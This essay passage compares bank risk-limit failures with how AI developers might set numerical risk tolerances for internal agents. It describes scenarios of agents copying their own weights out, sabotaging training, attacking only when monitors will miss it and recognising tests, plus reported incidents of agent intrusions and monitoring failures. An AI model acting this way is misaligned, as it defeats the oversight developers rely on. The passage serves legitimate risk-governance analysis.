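The traders had also hidden some of the losses. Emails and recorded calls suggested that they had avoided valuing their positions at prices they thought they could get, and the bank had to restate its first-quarter results. A loss limit is of little use if the people it constrains also report the losses.

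After the loss became public, the bank replaced the CIO's senior managers and took back about two years' pay from each London manager responsible for the portfolio. The directors cut the chief executive's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million. They also accepted recommendations that their risk committee receive more systematic reports on important limits and the responses to significant breaches, and that it have a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer (JPMorgan Chase, *Form 8-K*, 2013). Regulators in the United States and Britain fined the bank about $1 billion.

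JPMorgan still reported a record profit of $21.3 billion for the year. The loss was well within the bank's risk capacity, but nobody had decided in advance to let a portfolio meant as a hedge lose so much.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse failed to enforce its limits in a client-facing business in 2021, so having clients does not guarantee that a bank will enforce them. The client was Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune. Archegos bet on a few companies' shares through swaps. The bank passed the shares' gains and losses on to Archegos, which put up a deposit, called margin, in case it could not pay.

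Many of these deposits stayed fixed when share prices rose. Suppose Archegos put up $7.50 for a swap on $100 of shares. If the shares doubled in price, the bank paid Archegos the $100 gain but still held only $7.50 against $200 of shares, less than 4% of their value. A successful bet therefore left the bank less protected, and Archegos could use the gains to make more bets.

Credit Suisse had two main measures of what it could lose, according to the British bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (*Final notice from PRA to Credit Suisse*). "Potential exposure" was the main measure of the risk that a client would default before settling its debts. The credit risk department had to approve in advance any trade that would take a client over its limit on this measure. "Scenario exposure" was the loss in an imagined event, such as a crash in share prices.

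Archegos was far over both limits by the summer of 2020. On 16 July its scenario exposure passed $600 million, more than 240% of the limit, and six days later it reached $828 million, according to *Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*. The scenario exposure was over the limit almost every week until Archegos defaulted in March 2021. In August 2020 the bank calculated a potential exposure of $530 million, against a limit of $20 million.

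Credit Suisse had already passed up one chance to end its swaps with Archegos. In early 2020 the value of Archegos' investments fell from about $3.5 billion to $2 billion, which gave the bank the right to do so. Risk managers asked the unit that dealt with Archegos whether it was still happy with the deposits. The unit replied that it was "comfortable", and the swaps continued.

Risk managers later pressed for larger deposits, and in February 2021 the bank proposed new terms under which the deposits would rise with the risk. Archegos put off discussing them, and the bank kept waiting. It had no fixed date after which it would refuse new trades or demand the money.

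Meanwhile, the shares were rising, so the bank was paying Archegos its gains. BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank handed over $2.4 billion shortly before the collapse. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in total, more than 275 times its 2020 revenue from Archegos, which was less than $20 million.

The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate. After over 80 interviews in three months, its lawyers found that the risks had been "conspicuous" but that business and risk staff had repeatedly failed to act decisively. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees with a duty to monitor such risks. With so many involved, each could raise a concern, pass it on and reasonably believe that another would make the decision.

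Credit Suisse punished 23 people, including nine executives who lost their jobs, and recovered about $70 million in pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank £87 million. During the eight months of breaches, the people responsible for the account could exceed the limits without any comparable penalty.

Other banks that had Archegos as a client lost much less than Credit Suisse. Morgan Stanley lost $911 million, Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, and Goldman Sachs said its losses were immaterial. This doesn't show that their limits were better, because a lot depended on which banks sold the shares first when Archegos collapsed. But the market alone can't explain the size of Credit Suisse's loss.

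### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk and then changed an assumption it used to measure that risk. The bank's deposits had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. These lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more.

Silicon Valley Bank had a limit on how much its "economic value of equity", the estimated value of its assets minus that of its liabilities, would fall if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* found that the bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were climbing, managers responded by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank longer, a change the Federal Reserve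 considered poorly supported.

This assumption matters because cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, as long as depositors don't withdraw them. A simplified bank might have $100 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value if rates rise by one percentage point, and $90 billion of deposits that it expects to keep for two years. The same rise makes the deposits worth about $1.8 billion more to the bank, so its measured loss is $4.2 billion. If managers assume that the deposits will stay for five years, the gain becomes $4.5 billion and the measured loss falls to $1.5 billion, even though the bonds and depositors are the same.

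The bank was also more worried that falling rates would reduce its income over the next year or so, and it removed some of its hedges against rising rates. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a loss almost as large as its entire equity.

Silicon Valley Bank had assumed that its deposits would stay for years, but on 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of the total. Regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

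Few people were in a position to object to the new assumption. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and its senior managers' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and returns, with no measure of risk. The Federal Reserve also blamed itself, because its supervisors had been slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and to insist that it fix them. They did not issue a formal finding on its interest-rate models until November 2022.

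### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, raised its limits as it took more risk. In 2006 it decided to keep more investments instead of selling them to clients. It expanded in commercial property, private equity and loans for company takeovers, all of which can be hard to sell in a crisis.

Lehman limited the total loss it was prepared to risk in a year. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, traced the changes to this limit in his 2010 report. It was $2.3 billion for 2006 and $3.3 billion for 2007. Lehman raised it to $3.5 billion in September 2007 and to $4 billion that December, when the mortgage market was already in trouble, so a risk of $3.4 billion would have breached the limit in August but not at the end of the year.

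A growing firm can have good reason to raise its limits, but Lehman's limit rose much faster than its ability to bear losses. The limit increased by 74% between 2006 and the end of 2007, while shareholders' equity grew by about 17%.

Lehman also had a ceiling on the size and possible loss of any single transaction, but did not apply it to some of its large takeover loans. Its stress tests left out its investments in commercial property and private equity, which were among the main risks of the new strategy. In 2007 it moved its chief risk officer, who had opposed some of this risk-taking, to another job and replaced her with its former chief financial officer.

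Lehman lost about $6.7 billion in its last two reported quarters. The examiner still concluded that exceeding the limits did not give the bankrupt firm a good legal claim against its managers. Lehman had set the limits itself, and American law gives managers wide discretion over business decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, knew the firm was over its limits but did not make it reduce its risk.

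### Six ways a limit can fail

The four cases include at least six types of failure:

| Failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| The bank measures the wrong quantity | Lehman's stress tests omitted property and private equity |
| Staff change the metric under pressure | JPMorgan's new model; Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about deposits |
| A breach has no consequence | Archegos stayed over its limits for eight months |
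| Managers move the limit to fit the business | Lehman's limit rose from $2.3 billion to $4 billion |
| The risk function is too weak | Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for months; the CIO's risk staff deferred to traders |
| A favoured unit is exempt | JPMorgan's CIO had looser limits than the investment bank |

Measuring the wrong quantity is the only one of these failures that can ruin a bank whose staff follow every rule. Lehman could have stayed within the results of its stress tests and still bought any amount of commercial property. In the other failures, the bank had a usable warning, but somebody disabled it, ignored it or lacked the authority to act on it.

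A changed metric is particularly hard for outsiders to notice because the breach no longer appears. In February 2012, a director who saw only a list of current value-at-risk breaches would have concluded that JPMorgan had dealt with its problem. By contrast, someone looking only at Archegos' exposure would have seen a number above its limit every week.

Banks sometimes need to change their models and limits. JPMorgan had to prepare for new capital rules, and Silicon Valley Bank could have had evidence that its depositors were unusually loyal. A useful test is whether the bank would have made the same change, on the same evidence and just as quickly, if the change had raised the measured risk. Calculating the risk both ways for a while also helps. If JPMorgan had kept reporting the old figure of $132 million beside the new one of $66 million, its managers would have had to explain the difference.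 The same test applies to an AI company that revises a capability threshold as its models approach it.

Banks probably tolerate breaches because most do no harm. If a risk manager demands action in July and the client keeps making money until February, the manager looks overcautious and colleagues take the next warning less seriously. At Credit Suisse, an exposure at more than twice its limit became a normal part of the weekly report. A limit that is too strict makes this worse, because staff who exceed it every day for trivial reasons learn to ignore it.

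Exemptions for a favoured unit tend to cause the other failures. JPMorgan gave its Chief Investment Office more freedom because it trusted the unit, which then had weaker risk staff, a badly tested model and the authority to handle its own limit breaches. An AI company might trust its researchers in the same way, since they are employees and often know the most about the risks.

### What the limits caught

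The limits were fairly good at detecting trouble. Archegos was over its limits eight months before it defaulted, and Silicon Valley Bank had been in breach on and off for more than five years. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had already exceeded its value-at-risk limit by the end of January 2012, when the portfolio had lost about $100 million. If the bank had stopped the portfolio's growth then, it would probably have lost much less than the eventual $6.2 billion.

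The measures were worse at predicting the size of the loss. In July 2020, Credit Suisse's scenario put the possible loss from Archegos at $828 million, about 15% of the $5.5 billion the bank lost after the positions had grown. But the exposure was already three times the bank's limit, which was reason enough to act without an accurate forecast.

The four cases also make limits look worse than they are, because investigators write reports about disasters. When a trader exceeds a limit and sells enough the next day to get back under it, nobody outside the bank hears about it. Without a count of those cases, the four failures can show how limits break down but not how often.

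Some banks did avoid losses by acting on early warnings. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs' mortgage business lost money on ten trading days in a row. The losses were modest, but the firm noticed them because it checked its profits and losses every day. Joe Nocera's *Risk Mismanagement* (New York Times Magazine, 2009) describes how senior staff met to examine the positions and decided to reduce the firm's exposure, months before the mortgage market collapsed.

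In a 2008 report on 11 large financial firms, the Senior Supervisors Group found that some of the firms that did better early in the crisis had identified the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their risk. They shared information across the firm and compared several measures of risk instead of relying on one model.

### Did stronger risk functions go with smaller losses?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of more than 70 large American banking groups by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They scored each group on the strength and independence of its risk management. A group scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, or if its board's risk committee met often and had experienced members.

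Banking groups that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured from the worst falls in a group's share price. From 1995 to 2010, groups with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year.

Who the chief risk officer reports to may also matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. More conventional measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. One possible reason is that shareholders had wanted banks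 to take more risk, and boards that were responsive to shareholders allowed it.

It is hard to tell whether strong risk managers made these banks safer or whether cautious banks were more likely to appoint them. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two statistically, but they could not assign chief risk officers to banks at random. There is also evidence that a bank's attitude to risk persists. In *This Time Is the Same* (2012), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found that banks whose shares did badly in the Russian debt crisis of 1998 also tended to do badly, and were more likely to fail, in the crisis a decade later. Those banks had apparently kept the business models or culture that caused their poor performance in 1998.

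The research gives some support to the idea that a senior, independent risk manager reduces losses, which fits what went wrong at the CIO and at Silicon Valley Bank. None of these studies isolates the effect of numerical limits, which would be difficult because practically every large bank already had hundreds of them.

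## Can the risk from internal agents be put into numbers?

A developer can count how often its internal agents cause minor harm, but it can only estimate the yearly chance that they cause a catastrophe. The estimate has to come from a model of how the catastrophe might happen, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It can still help the developer compare its options and notice when the risk has grown, but it can't show that the risk is below a limit as strict as one in 10,000 a year.

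### Expected harm and ceilings on probability

A numerical tolerance usually takes one of two forms. One is a limit on *expected harm*. The company lists the scenarios it is worried about, multiplies the yearly probability p of each by its severity s, and adds up the results:

E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

The other is a *ceiling* on the yearly probability that the harm, S, exceeds a given size s:

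P(S > s) ≤ p

A bank's limit on value at risk is a ceiling of this kind.

The two forms can disagree about rare, enormous harms. Suppose a developer has two internal programmes. It will accept one expected death a year, or, if it uses a ceiling, a chance of one in 10,000 a year that more than 50 people die. All the figures are invented:

| Programme | Yearly chance of an accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Expected-harm limit | Ceiling |
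|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that test hacking tools | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | Passes | Fails |
| Agents that train later models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | Fails | Passes |

The ceiling allows the training programme because it treats 51 deaths and a billion deaths alike. Expected harm takes the difference into account, but the total then depends almost entirely on the probability that is hardest to estimate. If the chance of the larger accident were one in a billion, the expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to one, and the programme would be acceptable. Two experts who disagreed only about that probability could therefore reach opposite decisions.

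Regulators often deal with this by setting several ceilings, with lower probabilities for larger harms. Koessler and colleagues found this much more common in regulation than a single expected value, at least for deaths. If the developer added a second ceiling of one in ten million for accidents that kill over a million people, the training programme would fail it.

There is no consensus on how low risk limits should be. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI developer borrowing a figure from another industry could therefore choose among figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

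### Why numbers work for reactors and aircraft

American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare these rules with those of other countries and industries. France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Britain treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

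Operating experience can test only the looser of the American figures. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American goal, though the reactors differed greatly in design. A release expected once in a million reactor-years is far too rare to check this way.

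Engineers therefore calculate the rarer risks from failures that happen more often. They work backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and forwards from each initial failure to its possible outcomes. For example, a reactor might lose power from the grid once in 25 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of an accident is

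1/25 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1.6 in a million.

The plant can test its generators every month, so it can check whether one in 50 is about right without waiting for an accident. But the calculation is very sensitive to shared causes of failure. If one generator failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a flood, the chance of losing both is almost six times higher, and the chance of an accident rises to about nine in a million. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

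Aviation limits each type of catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight-hours, a figure based on accident records and a rough assumption. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, the total allowance is five accidents a year worldwide, which regulators can compare with the actual number. A single type of failure at its limit would occur about once in 20 years across the whole fleet.

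In these industries, engineers can test parts thousands of times, and designs stay in service for decades. Government agencies set the acceptable risk and inspect the operators. A company's most capable agent may be only a few months old, and unlike a generator, it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to set risk thresholds for AI. A risk threshold is about harm to society, whereas a capability threshold can restrict a harmless skill and miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also measure different dangers in the same unit. Without them, a company might accept a hundred times as much risk from automated research as from hacking without realising it. Setting a threshold before seeing the risk estimate also makes it harder for a company to declare whatever result it gets acceptable.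 And the company can meet the threshold with whatever safeguards work best, including ones invented after it wrote the policy.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. That division should matter less for internal use, because the developer employs the users and runs most of the systems involved.

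People also disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they deploy a model.

A third objection is that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. At JPMorgan, a new value-at-risk model ended a breach of a risk limit by producing a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge each step of a scenario, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

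Their compromise is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and to make most decisions by the latter. Suppose a developer will accept a chance of one in 10,000 a year that an agent copies its own weights out of the company. It estimates a one in 100 chance that the agent will seriously try this in a given year, and it expects its monitors to miss one attempt in five. If p is the agent's chance of defeating the security controls when nobody notices the attempt, the developer needs

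0.01 × 0.2 × p ≤ 0.0001,

so p can be at most 5%. The capability threshold could then be a 5% success rate in staged escapes, and any model above it would need better monitoring or fewer permissions.

The developer can measure the success rate much more easily than the risk. But the 5% threshold is only as reliable as the guess that the agent has a one in 100 chance of trying. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold should be 0.5%. The calculation at least makes the guess explicit, so critics can dispute it. It also shows when the threshold needs to change. If the developer doubles the share of attempts that its monitors miss, for instance by giving agents work that is harder to review, it has to halve the 5%.

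Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk estimate to settle a decision by itself. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its directors, run more tests or ask a regulator for permission. This approach seems right while the estimates are so poor. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have adopted capability thresholds without publishing any risk thresholds behind them, so outsiders can't tell what level of risk those capability thresholds are meant to allow.

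### What newer risk models can estimate

Researchers have since begun to build the models that this method needs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In one, Rodriguez and colleagues identify the steps that make a cyberattack expensive and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each. In another, Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering, working forwards from an AI model's abilities and backwards from possible harms.

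A framework by Murray and colleagues comes closest to producing a figure that a company could compare with its risk tolerance. Its users choose representative scenarios, divide each into steps, and estimate how often each step would succeed without AI. They then use test scores and other evidence to estimate how much AI changes those rates, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity scenarios.

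Cybersecurity is a favourable case because criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI, so modellers have data to start from. For misuse by insiders, they can draw on past cases of employees stealing trade secrets and sabotaging their employers. There is no comparable record of agents acting against their developer on their own initiative. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of relevant historical data hinders attempts to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Estimates for the two sources of internal risk, insiders and the agents themselves, may therefore differ greatly in quality.

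Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies tend to judge each risk separately in their safety policies and often don't address the total. If a developer judged five independent risks acceptable at one in 10,000 each, its total risk would be about one in 2,000. Risks are harder to add up when they involve different kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights. Researchers haven't settled whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model, or whether a company may offset it by reducing other risks.

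### What a clean record can prove

A developer might try to rely on experience instead of these models. If its agents have worked for a year without a catastrophe, that is some evidence of safety, and the developer can use statistics to estimate how much.

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of a catastrophe. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

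(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, for example, the developer can be fairly confident that the probability is below 1%.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026. If a fleet of that size ran for a year without a catastrophe, and each agent-year counted as one trial, the upper bound on the risk of catastrophe would be 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 per agent-year. For 30,000 agents, that bound still allows an average of three catastrophes a year.

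Running more agents doesn't lower the company-wide bound. A clean year with 300,000 agents would reduce the bound per agent-year to one in 100,000, but with ten times as many agents, the company-wide bound would still be three a year. Only more clean years can reduce it. To support a company-wide tolerance of one in 10,000 a year from the record alone, the developer would need about 30,000 clean years. Even a tolerance of one in 100 would take 300, and the developer will have replaced its models many times by then.

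The calculation also assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model often won't, because they have the same weights and so tend to have the same weaknesses. Two fleets of 30,000 agents could each have a one in 10,000 chance per agent of a dangerous failure in a year, yet the agents in one fleet might fail independently while those in the other all fail together, perhaps because a rare event triggers a shared flaw.

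| | Agents fail independently | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a clean year | 5% | 99.99% |
| Agents that fail in a bad year | Usually a few | 30,000 |

The average is the same in both situations, but a year without incidents is fairly strong evidence against the first and almost no evidence against the second. When copies share their flaws, a year of work by the whole fleet may be closer to one trial than to 30,000 independent trials. The second situation is also far more dangerous, because staff could probably contain a few rogue agents but might not be able to contain 30,000 at once.

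A record can also look clean because the developer missed failures. If a developer would notice only half of all serious failures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January intrusion, which suggests that detection is a practical problem. Sabotage of a later model's training could take much longer to find.

In principle, a developer could work around the shortage of data as nuclear engineers do, by dividing a catastrophe into more frequent steps. For example, a disaster might require an agent to attempt sabotage and a monitor to miss it. If each has a probability below one in 100, the combined probability is below one in 10,000. About 300 trials of each step without a failure would support those figures, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole sequence.

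But the two steps have to be independent, and for a capable agent they probably aren't. An agent might attempt sabotage only when it expects the monitor to miss it, so the monitor could catch 99% of the sabotage that testers stage but almost none of the real attempts.

### Words, experts and near misses

Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, this category includes cases where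 a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions.

Anthropic deserves credit for the change, because it shows that bad news can affect the rating. But nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk rose. If "very low" means about one in 10,000 and "low" means about one in 1,000, it rose tenfold. If the estimate was just below the boundary and is now just above it, the risk hardly changed. The assessment of Mythos Preview also shows that the risk can rise without a change in the label. The new rating did not require a particular response, and Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

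A rating can also be wrong because the facts behind it are wrong. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons after it discovered that some filters had been off for eleven months. A numerical estimate would have been wrong for the same reason. But if Anthropic had published how much it thought the filters reduced the risk, readers could have worked out how much the lapse increased it.

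Expert judgement is another substitute. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May. In an updated version, METR explains that the conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests.

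Sixteen people are too few to rule out much disagreement among staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. Staff who use a model every day may well be the best judges of whether it can do their jobs, but they have no special experience of catastrophes. A company could at least find out which of its experts forecast well by asking them to predict things that happen often, such as the number of serious alerts next month.

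Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a company can count them. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Anthropic's first search of its security tests found three intrusions in about 141,000 records, or about one in 47,000. With so few intrusions, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000, but it is much narrower than any defensible range for a catastrophe.

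To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from near misses, the company needs to know how often a near miss would become a catastrophe. If it has 20 near misses a year and one in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%. If the ratio is one in 100,000, the risk is 0.02%. Nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, and it could change as they become more capable. The count also rises when a company searches harder. Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion, so a company with few recorded near misses may just have poor monitoring. Near-miss counts are more useful as indicators for day-to-day limits than as estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

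Capability tests have a different weakness. When models score close to the maximum, a test is *saturated* and can't distinguish a model slightly above the pass mark from one far above it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't support a claim that the model is safely below the next one.

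### A limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*. This measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on a list of tasks.

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_N, its average loss is

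L = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower values. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and before they train it further to follow instructions and do tasks.

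*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He expects that by then the main methods of checking models for misalignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. So he wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

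OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar appeal a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

The proposal combines a measurable quantity with a response fixed in advance, both features of a good limit. It would also apply before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

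Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, so it misses much of what makes models capable. A cap on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't cover.

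Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. It compares open-weight reasoning models that have equal perplexity but come from different dates. Their scores on a general index of capability rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would probably also put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

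A more basic problem, Davidmanheim points out, is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.71 and 0.5. The second model looks much closer to any fixed limit, although neither is better at predicting text. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a common text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

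Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would reflect only a model's capability, so it wouldn't change when a developer gave the model more permissions. A cap could slow the growth of internal risk, but it couldn't determine how much risk a developer should accept from a particular internal use.

### Should companies publish their probabilities?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that developers should put numbers on the total risk they create. The three were writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but the paper gives their own views, not those of MIRI as a whole. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the policies provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much risk would be acceptable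 after all the safeguards were in place.

They argue that a company should do more than list the known dangers and guard against each one. It should also estimate the chance that it has failed to foresee a dangerous ability, failed to detect one, or failed to find an adequate safeguard. For example, a company that sees a 5% chance of having missed a dangerous ability can't put its total risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000 unless it thinks a missed ability would lead to catastrophe less than once in 500 times.

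Collman and colleagues want the policy to specify a process that produces well-calibrated estimates of risk before and after safeguards. They don't insist that the policy contain the numbers, since a company should keep updating them. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

One objection is that critics would attack any number a company gave. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing a number, because people can only correct an estimate they can see. They also expect honest estimates to look unacceptable and suspect this is why companies don't publish them. That is speculation about motives, but companies do have an incentive to withhold these estimates, since a developer that published a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would face trouble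 from its investors and regulators.

A better objection is that the numbers would be falsely precise. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks or to allocate money. Koessler and colleagues fear that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look more rigorous. People might take a developer's estimate of one in 12,500 more seriously than the word "low", even if both came from the same guess.

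A range is more honest than a single figure, but it has to be used with care. Suppose a developer thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100, and considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The middle of the range is about one in 3,000. But the overall probability is the average over the range,

(0.01 − 0.00001) / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.0014,

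or about one in 700. It is more than four times the middle figure because the highest values contribute most to the average. A developer that published only the middle figure would understate its own estimate of the risk, even if it had made every judgement in good faith.

The range would also be too wide to show whether the developer met a tolerance of one in 10,000, because that figure lies inside it. Calling the risk "low" would hide this uncertainty. If the developer published the range, directors and outsiders could at least see that it could not show it met the tolerance, and could ask which evidence would narrow the range most.

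## Should the tolerance for internal use be stricter, looser or the same?

The tolerance for serious harm to outsiders should be the same for internal and public use, although a developer may need quite different safeguards for each. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack suffers the same harm whether the agent responsible was publicly available or used only inside the company.

Many arguments for a looser or stricter tolerance confuse the size of a risk with how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer will accept a one in 1,000 chance a year that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe. If public use of an unfiltered model would make the chance one in 50, the developer needs filters that stop 95% of the dangerous attempts. If the chance is one in 2,000 when only employees use the model, the developer needs no filters for internal use. Employees get a less restricted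 model, but the tolerance is one in 1,000 for both uses. Justifying a different tolerance would require showing, for example, that the people at risk gain more from one kind of use or have agreed to it.

### Reasons to be more lenient inside the company

The first argument for a looser tolerance is that internal users are few, known to the company and under observation. Google reasons this way when it lets staff use models without the misuse safeguards it requires for the public.

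In practice, observation has been patchy. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies have not necessarily had much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

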